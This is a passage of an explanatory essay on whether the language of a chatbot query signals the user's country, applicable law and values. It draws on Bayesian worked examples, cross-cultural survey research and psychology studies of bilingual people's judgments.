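# The language of a query as a signal of the user's cultural background

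## Language, culture and country in a chatbot query

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude take questions in dozens of languages, and their answers can change with the language of the question. Part of that change is what the person wants, since someone who writes in Chinese usually hopes to read Chinese. But the language can also affect which country's rules the answer describes, which foods or products it recommends, and how much weight it gives to family duty or personal choice. The chatbot then behaves as if the language showed where the person lives or what they believe, which can lead to unsuitable answers for people who live outside the country their language suggests.

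A woman who works in Germany and has just heard that her job will end might ask a chatbot, in Chinese, how unemployment insurance works, without naming a country. She needs an explanation of German law in Chinese. According to the Bundesportal, the German government's online portal for public services, she can claim at least six months of benefit if she spent at least 12 of the last 30 months in insured employment. The benefit is 60 percent of her pay after the usual deductions, or 67 percent if she has a child. The Federal Employment Agency requires people to register as jobseekers three months before their job ends, or within three days of hearing the news if they have less notice than that. Those who miss the deadline face a period without benefit.

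Unemployment insurance works differently in other countries. Under the National People's Congress' *Social Insurance Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010), a worker needs one year of contributions and can draw benefit for at most 12, 18 or 24 months, depending on how long they paid in. The provincial government sets the amount. In the United States, each state runs its own programme, and most pay for no more than 26 weeks, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Benefits*. The order of the steps matters more to her than the sums. Chinese law requires the worker to take papers from the former employer to an employment agency, and the Department of Labor advises people to contact the state agency as soon as possible after they become unemployed. Both procedures start after the job ends, so if she followed either of them in Germany, she could miss a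 deadline that passed while she was still employed.

Wang and Suresh (2026) also use unemployment insurance as an example in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, an audit of how chatbots answer questions about public rules when the user doesn't name a country. They found that the language of the question correlated with the country whose rules the model described.

### What the language might indicate

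The *query language* is the language the user writes the question in. It could be evidence about at least five separate facts about the woman in Germany: the language she wants the answer in, the country she lives in, the country she comes from, the law that applies to her, and her values.

The safest inference is that she wants to read Chinese, though she will need the German word *Arbeitslosengeld* (unemployment benefit) when she deals with the office. Her country of residence is much less certain, because people take their language with them when they move. Her origin is also uncertain, since she may come from mainland China, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia, or have grown up in Hamburg with Chinese-speaking parents.

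The law that applies to a user may be that of neither the country they live in nor the country they come from. The Federal Employment Agency directs EU citizens who lose a job to the employment service of the country where they last worked, and special provisions cover people who live in one country and work in another. People who write in Chinese are also subject to different bodies of law. Taiwan, for example, has its own statutes, and *TW-LegalBench* (2026), which tests how well models know them, includes questions on labour disputes and tax that depend on numerical thresholds specific to Taiwan.

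A user's values are the hardest thing to infer from the language of a query. When a model answers a question about marriage or a career, it relies on certain norms, institutions and examples, which make up the answer's *cultural frame*. A model that chooses this frame by the query language is using the language as a *cultural proxy*, an easily observed feature that stands in for the person's culture. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2024) explicitly adopts the working assumption that a language can stand for its dominant culture. The paper also lists weak points in this assumption. French is used in Senegal as well as in France, yet people tend to give more significance to French writing from France, and some Egyptians post their opinions online in English.

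Researchers still use language as a proxy for cultural background, though they know it is a poor one, because every query has a language. Users have to state their health system, local guidelines or beliefs explicitly, and often do not, as Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) observe in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*. In their example, a medical question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid, a patient in Buenos Aires or a community health worker in rural Oaxaca. These people share most of a language but differ in clinical norms and in the treatment they can get. How much more likely a language makes one country than another depends on who uses the system.

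### People whose language and situation diverge

A mismatch between language and country is common among several large groups of users. Multilingual people choose a language to suit the task. An accountant in Nairobi who speaks Swahili with her family may ask a question about Kenyan tax in English because she does all her accounts in English. A *diaspora user* lives outside the country that people associate with the user's language or family. For example, a nurse in Vienna who asks in Turkish about parental leave may want the Austrian rules, but she may later need Turkish rules about a flat she has inherited in Izmir.

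A *heritage language* is a language that a person learned at home but that is not the main language of the society around them. A student in Los Angeles who learned Korean from her parents may write to a chatbot in Korean for practice, although she has always lived in California. Her use of Korean is good evidence about her family background, but it is a poor guide to what school system or health insurance she has.

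Other people use *code-switching*, which some authors call code-mixing, the use of two or more languages within one conversation or sentence. The woman in Germany might well write 我怎么申请 Arbeitslosengeld?, "How do I apply for Arbeitslosengeld?" Chinese is the *matrix language* of this sentence, the one that supplies the grammar. A system that relied only on the matrix language would miss the German word, which is the only word that points to the right country.

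A bicultural person's judgments may change with cues such as language, an effect psychologists call *cultural frame switching*. If a person's values shift somewhat between two languages, a model whose answers also shift is not necessarily misreading that person, though the change in the person and the change in the model still need separate evidence.

### How the language reaches the answer

A large language model, the kind of system behind these chatbots, writes an answer piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the query and whatever it has already written. For an answer that consists of the tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, the probability of the whole is

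P(answer | query) = P(w₁ | query) × P(w₂ | query, w₁) × P(w₃ | query, w₁, w₂) × …

The probability of each token in the answer depends on the query, including its language, so the model doesn't need a separate step to infer the country. If the Chinese term for unemployment insurance, 失业保险, appeared in the training text mostly near the names of mainland Chinese laws and offices, the model becomes more likely to write those names. Once it has written one, the rest of the answer depends on that name too, and a passage about provincial benefit rates is then more likely than one about a German deadline.

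Wang and Suresh consider this kind of co-occurrence a plausible cause of what they observed, but their audit could not separate it from the effects of translation, human feedback in training, or hidden instructions from the provider. Some products may therefore include an explicit step that an outside observer cannot easily detect. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) names the broader phenomenon, in which a model infers a user's background from implicit cues in the prompt, such as its language, and tailors the response to that inference.

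A model's *default* is what it assumes when the user has not specified something. Its *jurisdictional default* is the country whose laws and public services it assumes apply when nobody has named one.

In everyday use, a chatbot may have more information than the query alone. The company or public office that runs it can write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. On a German job centre's website, the system prompt could name the country, and the woman's question would no longer be ambiguous. The service may also have an approximate location from her phone or network address, or a memory of past conversations. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised models affect their users over time, gave its models summaries of earlier conversations and answers to a questionnaire. Earlier turns of the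 same conversation can also provide information, even when they contain only hints. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used purpose-built dialogues in which each user turn contained one small cue, such as a food or a hobby, and never named the person's race, gender or age.

Experiments on query language usually remove most of this context. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) sent every request for advice as a new call with no system prompt or history. In some conditions he added a *country label*, an explicit statement such as "I am from India", to compare its effect with that of the language. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of language, but the result describes the chatbot's default behavior, and a user whose chatbot remembers an address in Leipzig may get a different answer.

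### Two opposite errors

A chatbot can infer too much from the language of a query. Because the woman writes in Chinese, it might explain the insurance of mainland China. It can also ignore her background and translate the answer it would give an American, which describes state agencies and a 26-week limit. Both answers would be in equally fluent Chinese, so she would have little reason to suspect a problem. Wang and Suresh point out that users usually have to notice such a mismatch themselves, and newcomers to a country are the least able to do so.

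Both errors can occur only when the right answer to a question depends on the person's circumstances. Bui and colleagues contrast how a drug acts in the body, which is the same everywhere, with medical screening guidelines, which differ between countries.

Errors about values are harder to identify, because no law settles what an Indian or Japanese user should be told about marriage, but they do seem to occur. Jeripity Venkata found that models gave users from India and Nigeria more individualist advice than local survey answers would predict, apparently disregarding the users' background. The same models treated Japanese users as more group-oriented than Japanese respondents describe themselves, apparently relying on a stereotype.

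Wang and Suresh cite a report of Canadian accountants who had to correct AI-generated guidance because it applied American tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. If the clients wrote in English, the model may have treated the language as a sign that they were in the United States, or it may apply American rules by default in any language. Putting the same question in French would help distinguish these explanations. An answer based on American rules would favour the second, while one based on France's rules would suggest that the model infers the country from the language.

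The distinction matters because fixing one error can cause the other. A developer who gave all users the same content in translation would never read too much into a language, but would fail everyone whose circumstances differ from those the original answer was written for. *Localisation*, or fitting an answer to a particular country or community, helps only if the system has the right country or community. Tests can also discourage localisation. Bui and colleagues describe a health chatbot for Indian women that lost marks for locally appropriate answers on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with scoring rules that follow Western clinical norms. Some of its dietary advice lost marks because it did not match a list of fish on the American market.

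### Surveys, cultural dimensions and model judges

To judge whether an answer fits one culture better than another, researchers most often use the World Values Survey (WVS), which has put a standard questionnaire to representative national samples since 1981 and covers almost 120 societies. Its topics include religion, family, work, gender equality and democracy. Researchers give a model the same questions, or compare its advice with a country's average answers. The *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) condenses the survey results into two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects the importance of religious doctrine. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. Because the samples are national, there is no obvious benchmark for a Chinese speaker in Germany. A researcher has to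 compare the answer she gets with the average for either China or Germany, and she may differ from both.

A second measure, the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture*, places countries on six scales that run roughly from 0 to 100: individualism, power distance, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Individualism is the extent to which people feel independent rather than interdependent members of a larger whole. Power distance is the extent to which the less powerful accept and expect an unequal distribution of power. Hofstede compared his maps to rough climate maps and warned of variation within countries. According to Saint Joseph's University's *The Dimensions of National Culture*, the scales distinguish countries rather than individuals. A country's score is therefore a weak basis for guessing about one user.

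Free-text answers also have to be scored, and human scorers are slow and expensive. Many studies therefore use a language model as a judge. The model receives the answer and a scoring guide, and returns a score, a label or a preference between two answers. Jeripity Venkata had two models score each piece of advice from 1 to 5 on Hofstede's contrast between individualism and collectivism, then subtracted the national WVS average on a related question, rescaled to the same range. In his example of a woman's career after marriage, the Indian average is 2.08, so advice that scores 3.9 is 1.82 points more individualist than the survey average.

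Such a gap is only as reliable as the model that judges the answers. In English, strong judges have matched human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, according to the survey in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), though they tend to favour longer answers and their own output. Agreement is much weaker across languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges on question-and-answer pairs with identical content in different languages and found that the verdicts changed with the language, most of all where training text is scarce. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) puts the average agreement in that work, over 25 languages, at about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A difference between two scores may therefore come from the judge and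 not from the answers, which is a particular problem for research on query language. Wang and Suresh had a bilingual person label all 2,520 answers by hand instead of using a model judge, because the judge may have default countries of its own.

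## What can be inferred about a person from the language they write in

The language of a query makes some backgrounds more likely and others less likely, much as an accent does on the telephone. How far it should change a chatbot's assumptions depends on who writes in that language and on who uses the chatbot in the first place. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, combines the two:

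P = P(language | background) × P / P(language)

P(background | language) is the probability that a user has a certain background, given the language of the query. P(background) is the *base rate*, the share of all users who have that background. P(language | background) is the share of users with that background who write in the language, and P(language) is the share of all users who write in it.

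### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers. A chatbot service has 30,000 users in Turkey, 95 percent of whom write to it in Turkish, and 10,000 users of Turkish descent in Germany, 40 percent of whom do. Nobody else uses it. If each user sends one query, the service receives 28,500 Turkish queries from Turkey and 4,000 from Germany, so the probability that a Turkish query comes from Turkey is

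28,500 / (28,500 + 4,000) = 0.88

This probability would be 0.75 from the base rate alone, because three quarters of the service's users live in Turkey. Knowing the language raises it by only 13 percentage points.

Now suppose the query arrives over a German internet connection. Perhaps 2 percent of users who live in Turkey appear to be in Germany, because they are travelling or use a VPN (a service that routes internet traffic through another place). For users who live in Germany, the figure is 97 percent. That leaves 570 Turkish-language queries from residents of Turkey and 3,880 from residents of Germany, so the probability that the user lives in Germany is now 3,880 / 4,450, or 0.87.

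The connection reverses the conclusion because it separates the two groups much better than the language does. A user in Turkey is about 2.4 times as likely to write Turkish as a user in Germany (0.95 / 0.40), but a user in Germany is almost 50 times as likely to have a German connection (0.97 / 0.02). Statisticians call such a figure a likelihood ratio. The odds of Turkey against Germany start at 3 to 1, and each piece of evidence multiplies them:

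3 × (0.95 / 0.40) × (0.02 / 0.97) ≈ 0.15, or about 1 to 7

This multiplication assumes that language and connection are unrelated among people in the same country. If the people in Turkey who connect through Germany are mostly returned emigrants who write in German, a Turkish query over a German connection is even more likely to come from Germany.

A system without the connection data might treat every Turkish query as coming from Turkey. It would be right 88 percent of the time, but each of the 4,000 users in Germany who wrote in Turkish would get an answer for the wrong country. An average accuracy score does not show that all the mistakes affect this group. A mistake does little harm when the question is about a recipe and a great deal when it is about a legal deadline, so the subject of the question matters in deciding when a system should ask the user.

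### The users of a service and the speakers of a language

The base rate has to describe the service's users, because only they send it queries. People in Turkey outnumber people of Turkish descent in Germany by far more than three to one, so a base rate for all Turkish speakers would put the probability that a Turkish query came from Turkey well above 0.88. A chatbot on a German health insurer's website might have the same 10,000 users in Germany but only 1,000 in Turkey. If their language habits were the same as before, the chatbot would receive 950 Turkish queries from Turkey and 4,000 from Germany, and the probability would drop to 0.19.

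Chinese queries to American chatbots are an example of this gap. Most of the world's Chinese speakers live in mainland China, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* lists Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Germany, and not mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao. People who use ChatGPT in unlisted places risk losing their accounts, and OpenAI also blocks users who pay with a method from an unsupported country. OpenAI has a similar rule for the programming interface that other companies use to build its models into their products, and treats any place missing from its list as unsupported. The woman in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance in Chinese can therefore use ChatGPT normally, while a cousin in Shanghai would have to get around the restrictions.

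Some people in mainland China probably get around the restriction, though the list doesn't show how many. Mainland residents must still make up a much smaller share of ChatGPT's Chinese-writing users than of Chinese speakers in general. Because the restriction depends on where people are, not where they come from, it weakens inferences about residence more than inferences about origin. A student from Chengdu who now lives in Melbourne counts as a user in Australia, though she may share many of the tastes and family expectations of people in Chengdu. If a Chinese company offers a chatbot mainly within mainland China, its users would more likely be mainland residents.

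A language model may not learn either base rate, because the people who wrote its Chinese training text are a different population from the people who write to it in Chinese. Any lean towards mainland institutions that it picked up from that text can therefore persist even in a service that mainland residents cannot officially use.

A person's script or dialect can narrow down their likely background. Traditional Chinese characters make Taiwan or Hong Kong more likely, and simplified characters point to mainland China, Singapore or Malaysia. AlKhamissi and colleagues used each language as a proxy for its dominant culture in their experiments, but they suggest that prompts in a local dialect can reduce the ambiguity when several populations share a language.

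Subtler traces of a person's history are harder to use. Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?*, describe an experiment in which heritage speakers of Vietnamese in Germany listened to Vietnamese sentences while looking at four objects. Vietnamese has different verbs for wearing a shirt and wearing earrings, but German uses *tragen* for both. When the speakers heard the Vietnamese verb for one of these items, the other distracted them because *tragen* fits both. The experiment measured listening, however, and does not establish that a chatbot could detect this influence of German in a typed question.

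### Why English is the weakest clue

A language is strong evidence for a country if people there often write in it and people elsewhere rarely do. If, to use invented figures again, 95 percent of users in Turkey and one in 10,000 users in Brazil write in Turkish, a Turkish query almost rules out Brazil. English doesn't separate countries this way. OpenAI's list includes the United States, Britain, Nigeria, Kenya, India, Singapore and the Philippines, and many people write English at work in countries where it has no official use.

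Suppose that 98 percent of a service's American users and 70 percent of its Indian users write in English, and that the two groups are equally large. An English query then raises the probability that the user is American only from 0.50 to 0.58. With a different base rate, the probability would also change little. If a chatbot gives American tax rules to an accountant in Nairobi, her use of English is only weak evidence for its assumption that she is American. The assumption must come mainly from somewhere else, such as the share of American text in the chatbot's training data.

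Writing in English may be stronger evidence about the person than about their country. Where people learn English at school, someone who writes it fluently is more likely to have a long education or an office job. Education and occupation are also related to values, so this could affect a guess about the person's values.

### From country to values

For a question about unemployment insurance, the right country is most of what a system needs, but people in one country disagree about marriage or a career. To use the query language as a guide to values, the system must infer a country from the language and then infer the person's values from the country:

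P(value | language) = sum over countries of P(value | country) × P(country | language)

The formula assumes that once the country is known, the language provides no further information about values. With the invented Turkish service, suppose that 60 percent of the users in Turkey and 40 percent of those in Germany think adult children should follow their parents' wishes about marriage. The probability that a person who writes in Turkish agrees is

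0.60 × 0.88 + 0.40 × 0.12 = 0.58

Without the language, the estimate would have been 0.55. The language clearly changed the probability of each country, but it changed the estimate of the person's opinion by only about 0.03. Even if we were certain that the user lives in Turkey, the estimate would rise no higher than 0.60.

How much real countries differ is an empirical matter. Researchers divide the total variance in people's answers, a measure of how widely the answers are spread, into variance between country averages and variance among people within each country:

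share between countries = variance between / (variance between + variance within)

In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) used data from 558 studies to estimate how much of the variance in cultural values lies between countries. The studies had used Hofstede's scales or compatible ones. Taras, Steel and Kirkman sorted the data into 32 countries and regions and examined four dimensions: individualism, power distance, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. Between 16 and 21 percent of the variance lay between countries, and the rest lay within them. A between-country share of 100 percent would mean that everyone in a country held identical values, and a share of zero would mean that all countries had the same average.

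Each data point in that analysis was the average of a sample, such as a group of students or managers. Averaging hides the differences within each sample, so country probably explains less of the variation among individuals. Taras and colleagues cite individual-level results that fit this. Hofstede reported that country accounted for 4.2 percent of the variance in his survey responses, and Gerhart and Fang's later reanalysis of his data put it at 1 to 7 percent. These figures are low partly because single survey answers are noisy. But Hofstede's respondents all worked in information technology, which should have made people within each country more alike than the general population.

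In *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture*, Ng, Woo and colleagues (2016) tested the link between language and values by sorting 144,857 workers into 31 major language groups. The groups explained 7 to 17 percent of the variance in personal values. They explained 3 to 12 percent of the variance in personality, a benchmark that few people would describe as a product of culture, and the difference was not significant. By this test, language is about as good a guide to people's values as to their personality.

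These percentages are easier to judge when converted into how much they improve a guess. If a grouping explains a share *s* of the variance, knowing a person's group reduces the typical error of a guess by a fraction 1 − √(1 − *s*). The last column of the table applies this formula to the published shares.

| Source | Grouping | What was compared | Variance between groups | Reduction in typical error |
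|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taras and colleagues | Country or region | Sample averages on four Hofstede dimensions | 16–21% | 8–11% |
| Gerhart and Fang, cited by Taras and colleagues | Country | Individual answers in Hofstede's survey | 1–7% | 1–4% |
| Ng and colleagues | Language group | Values of individual workers | 7–17% | 4–9% |

People's answers overlap a great deal even between countries with clearly different averages. For example, one country's average might be a standard deviation above the mean of all country averages, and another's a standard deviation below it. If country accounts for 20 percent of the variance and the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring country will outscore one from the lower-scoring country 76 percent of the time. With Hofstede's 4.2 percent, the figure is 62 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance.

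The size of the difference also depends on the value. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) compared three sets of data, including World Values Survey answers from representative samples in 62 countries. It found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere rated autonomy, close relationships and competence as very important. The exception was conformity, which concerns obedience and restraint towards others. It was the only kind of value that looked like a good marker of a shared national culture. A user's country may therefore be some guide to how she weighs her parents' expectations, but a much poorer guide to whether she wants to make her own decisions.

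Other characteristics can predict values better than country does. Taras and colleagues found that occupation accounted for close to half of the variance in power distance, even though they used only seven occupational categories. Occupation predicted masculinity less well than country did. For individualism, the best statistical grouping had four classes, which followed personal and national wealth more than geography. A lawyer in Shanghai may thus have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Manhattan than to those of a builder in her own city. Taras and colleagues caution that this similarity would not extend to language, food or traditions, for which country may be the better guide. For a chatbot, the user's country is a better basis for suggesting a holiday dish than for deciding how much independence to recommend.

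### The dispute over language as a proxy

There is a reasonable case for using language as a proxy for culture. Every query has a language, languages correlate with countries, and countries correlate to some extent with values. Taras and colleagues criticise equating country with culture, but they also explain why the two should be related. Schools, media and political institutions mostly operate within national borders, and for most of history travel was too slow and expensive for people to mix widely. A common language probably has a similar effect, since people read, watch and argue in the languages they know.

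Critics object that the correspondence between language and culture is too loose. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) cites the linguist Claire Kramsch for the point that languages and cultures do not always match. English speakers do not share a single set of values, and the Nordic countries express what is in many ways one culture in several languages. Defenders of the proxy can accept all this, because an imperfect clue is still evidence, and by Bayes' rule a system that ignored the language would be discarding it.

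That defence works only if the system keeps track of its uncertainty. Bayes' rule gives Turkey a probability of 0.88 in the worked example, but a chatbot that uses language as a proxy acts as if the probability were 1. If it then gives the user the average Turkish opinion, it makes the same mistake about values, treating that opinion as if it were certainly the user's. Even if a chatbot has to choose one answer, it can state which country it has assumed, so that a user in Germany at least notices the problem.

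Another criticism is that "culture" covers several things, and language predicts some of them better than others. As Bui and colleagues recount, Hershcovich and colleagues distinguished four in 2022: linguistic form, common ground (the knowledge that people take for granted), the topics people talk about, and values. Although the woman in Germany shares a written language with readers in Shanghai, she shares the knowledge of what a job centre is with her German colleagues. Adilazuarda and colleagues made a related point in 2024 by classifying the proxies that researchers use for culture into demographic ones, such as region or religion, and semantic ones, such as food. A model could pass a test on food by naming the right festival dishes for Turkey and still give advice on marriage that is wrong for most Turkish users.

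Xu and colleagues asked their questions only in English and told the model which of 18 national backgrounds to adopt, rather than using language as a proxy for culture. They did this partly because models are less capable in some languages than in others. In a preliminary test, Llama 3, a model trained mainly on English, matched Chinese survey answers less well when they questioned it in Chinese than in English. Changing the language can therefore alter a model's competence as well as its cultural assumptions, which complicates any experiment that doesn't separate the two effects.

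Their solution addresses the step from language to country but not the step from country to values. They scored the model against each country's most common survey answer, which ignores disagreement within countries. If most variation in values is within countries, as Taras and colleagues found, a model could score perfectly and still misjudge many users.

Defenders of using language as a proxy for culture also argue that, although occupation and wealth may predict values better, a short query seldom reveals them, and many users would resent a chatbot that tried to work out their social class. This is a good reason not to replace one guess with a more intrusive one, but it does not show that the chatbot needs to guess. It has to settle on a country to explain unemployment insurance, but it can discuss a difficult decision about marriage by asking what matters to the person or describing several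 options. The case for the proxy is therefore strongest for law, food and local customs, where a country is necessary or informative, and weakest for personal values.

All these estimates also assume that people who choose a language for a particular query resemble its other speakers, which may not be true. For instance, Egyptians who post in English could differ in schooling or politics from those who post in Arabic.

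## Studies of multilingual people: language choice and values

A bilingual person may give different answers in her two languages. The Turkish-speaking nurse in Vienna might put more weight on her parents' wishes when she thinks about marriage in Turkish than in German. A chatbot whose advice changed in the same direction would match her only if the change were of similar size. Suppose her own answers on a five-point scale differ by 0.2 points between the languages and the chatbot's advice differs by 0.8. Three quarters of the change in the advice would then have no counterpart in her own answers.

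Psychologists have found that changing the language can alter people's answers in two ways. One depends on the culture people associate with the language, and the other on whether the language is foreign to them.

### Cultural frame switching

The best-known experiment on cultural frame switching used pictures rather than language as the cue. In *Multicultural Minds*, Hong, Morris, Chiu and Benet-Martínez (2000) showed students in Hong Kong either Chinese symbols, such as a dragon, or American ones, such as Superman. The students then looked at a picture of one fish swimming ahead of a group and explained its behaviour. An explanation could be internal to the fish, such as that it was leading the others, or external, such as that the others were chasing it. Earlier research had found external explanations more common among Chinese people than among Americans. The students favoured external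 explanations more after seeing Chinese symbols than after seeing American ones.

About 25 years later, a team that included Thomas Talhelm of the University of Chicago found the same effect in Hong Kong and among students in mainland China. According to Chicago Booth's *Young Chinese People Have Become Bicultural*, a similar experiment found no frame switching among about 250 mainland adults born before 1978, when China began its reform and opening policy. Talhelm concludes that switching requires some openness to another culture and exchange with it, not just knowledge of it. By that reasoning, someone could learn good English at school and still not switch frames when writing it.

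In *Language and the Bicultural Self* (2002), Ross, Xun and Wilson randomly assigned Chinese-born students in Canada to answer in Chinese or English, and compared them with Canadian-born students who answered in English. The Chinese-born students who answered in Chinese mentioned groups and relationships more often when describing themselves, reported lower self-esteem, and agreed more with Chinese cultural views. Those assigned English answered much like the Canadian-born students. Because the language was assigned at random, the difference between the two Chinese-born groups can't be explained by more traditional students preferring to write in Chinese.

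Other experiments found narrower effects. *Am I doing better than you?* (Lee, Oyserman and Bond, 2010) reports three studies in which Chinese students rated themselves more favourably in English than in Chinese. Kemmelmeier and Cheng (2004) gave students in Hong Kong a questionnaire on how far they saw themselves as independent individuals and how far as part of a web of relationships (interdependence). Students who answered in English scored higher on independence, but language made no difference to their interdependence scores. According to Dixon and Robinson-Riegler (2020), Kemmelmeier and Cheng proposed that interdependence was always so prominent in these students' minds that a cue as weak as the language of a form could not shift it.

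The effect can also be reversed. In 2007, Dixon repeated the test with mainland Chinese students who were learning English and were less bicultural than the Hong Kong group. Dixon and Robinson-Riegler report that these students scored lower on independence in English than in Chinese. A chatbot that became more individualist in English would have shifted in the same direction as the Hong Kong students and opposite to the mainland students, even though both groups had the same two languages.

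Some of the difference in answers between languages may have nothing to do with culture. Hu et al. cite evidence that acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question states, is stronger in a foreign language. This could raise independence scores on an English questionnaire, but it should also raise interdependence scores, which did not change in Kemmelmeier and Cheng's data.

Switching languages can change people's answers without bringing them close to the views of the other culture. Chinese students in Britain who took a survey in Mandarin gave almost the same answers as students in Beijing. Taking the survey in English changed a range of answers by about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly as much as the answers differed between countries, but the English answers were still not close to those of British students. A chatbot would have misjudged these students if it had treated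 English as a sign of British values or assumed that their answers would be the same in both languages.

People also differ in how they respond to the same cue. In *Negotiating Biculturalism* (2002), Benet-Martínez and colleagues asked whether Chinese Americans felt that their two cultural identities were compatible or opposed. In three studies, those who felt they were compatible gave more external explanations after Chinese cues and more internal ones after American cues. Those who felt they were opposed did the reverse. A group average can hide such a split. If 60 percent of a group moved 0.3 points towards the cue's culture and 40 percent moved 0.3 points away, the average would move by only 0.06 points, a fifth of each person's change. A chatbot cannot tell from the language of a query which kind of person wrote it.

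Press reports have sometimes turned these findings into the claim that people change personality when they change language. *Language and personality*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, traced one such story to a study of Hispanic American women in Milwaukee. The study measured only certain traits, such as self-sufficiency, and the change appeared only in women who were bicultural as well as bilingual.

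The experiments give some support to the idea that a bicultural person's answers can change with the language. But they measured how people describe themselves and explain events, not what advice people want about a marriage or a career. The nurse in Vienna might feel more bound to her parents when she writes in Turkish and still want a chatbot to help her think through a decision as she would in German.

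### The foreign-language effect in moral dilemmas

The second effect appears in people with no particular tie to the culture of their second language. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, used the footbridge dilemma, a standard problem in moral psychology. A small train will kill five people unless someone stops it by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path, killing him. Pushing him is the utilitarian choice because it saves the most lives. In their first experiment, 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel read the problem either in their native language or in one they had learned later. The share who chose to push the man was 20 percent in the native language and 33 percent in the foreign language.

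Costa and colleagues suggest that a foreign language arouses less emotion, so the horror of pushing someone weighs less against the number of lives. But culture could also have explained the result of the first experiment. The participants in the United States had used Spanish as their foreign language, and because Spanish-speaking societies tend to be more collectivist than English-speaking ones, Spanish might have made them think more about the common good. The second experiment therefore tested 397 native speakers of Spanish and 328 native speakers of English in both languages, with each person answering in only one. The table gives the share who chose to push the man.

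| Native language | Answered in Spanish | Answered in English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 19% | 47% |
| English | 40% | 18% |

If the culture of the language had caused the effect, one language would have raised the figure for both groups. Instead, English raised it by 28 points for Spanish speakers and lowered it by 22 points for English speakers. The average effect of using English rather than Spanish is thus

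(28 − 22) / 2 = 3 percentage points

while the average effect of using a foreign rather than a native language is

(28 + 22) / 2 = 25 percentage points.

Costa and colleagues also gave the participants a less emotional version, in which they could pull a switch to send the train towards one man instead of five. About 80 percent pulled it in either language. This helps to rule out that people answer more randomly in a foreign language, since random answers would have lowered that figure towards 50 percent. In the second experiment, all the students in a classroom used the same language, so differences between classes might account for part of the gap.

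Other researchers have found the same pattern. In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, 12.8 percent of Italian speakers approved of pushing the man when they read the problem in Italian, compared with 40 percent of those who read it in German or English. The difference was not significant for the switch version.

The effect looked smaller when researchers pooled many experiments. In *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined 46 samples with 9,672 participants. They found an overall standardised difference (*g*) of 0.23, which means the gap between the two language groups was 0.23 times the spread of answers within the groups. The difference was 0.32 for personal dilemmas such as the footbridge, where the person has to harm someone directly. Zhu and colleagues found no reliable effect for impersonal dilemmas or everyday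 moral judgments.

A common formula puts Costa and colleagues' percentages on roughly the same scale:

*d* = ln(odds in the foreign language / odds in the native language) × √3 / π

The effect in the first experiment comes to about 0.37, close to Zhu and colleagues' average of 0.32 for personal dilemmas. The effect in the second comes to about 0.70, more than twice that average. With an effect of 0.32, if 20 percent of a group would push the man when asked in their own language, about 31 percent would do so when asked in a foreign one. The true effect may be smaller. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, cites a meta-analysis that also found the effect only in personal dilemmas but put it below the usual threshold for a small effect.

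How well people know the foreign language seems to explain some of the disagreement. In Costa and colleagues' second experiment, using the foreign language raised utilitarian choices by 32 points among less proficient participants and by 20 points among more proficient ones. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022), another meta-analysis, confirmed the effect for footbridge dilemmas and found fewer utilitarian choices among more proficient people. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024), a review of 57 studies, reports that proficiency matters for personal dilemmas but rarely for impersonal ones. *Wait, Did I Do That?*, a thesis that tried to repeat the original result with highly proficient English speakers, found that language did not affect the first choice people made in either its German sample (119 people) or its Dutch sample (68). An accountant in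 Nairobi who has worked in English for years may therefore show little or no effect.

A chatbot that gave more utilitarian moral advice in English would shift in the same direction as Spanish speakers who learned English at school, and in the opposite direction from native English speakers who learned Spanish. The query language alone does not show which group a user belongs to. Heritage speakers fit neither group, and Costa and colleagues excluded people who had grown up with the second language. For a student in Los Angeles who learned Korean from her parents, it isn't clear which language would count as foreign.

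It is also unclear which answer better represents the person. Someone who would push the man in English but not in Spanish may have reasoned more calmly in English, or may have lost touch with a conviction she holds. Even a model that reproduced her shift exactly might be repeating a lapse she would rather avoid.

### Four languages and two conversations

The researchers chose the language in all these experiments, but chatbot users choose their own, and their reasons affect what the choice can reveal. Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bilingual*, observed this choice among students in Curaçao and Aruba, two Caribbean islands where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a Creole in daily life. The Creole is called Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba, and the two forms differ mainly in spelling. Papiamentu is the main language in almost four in five homes in Curaçao,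 but Dutch is the language of administration and secondary school.

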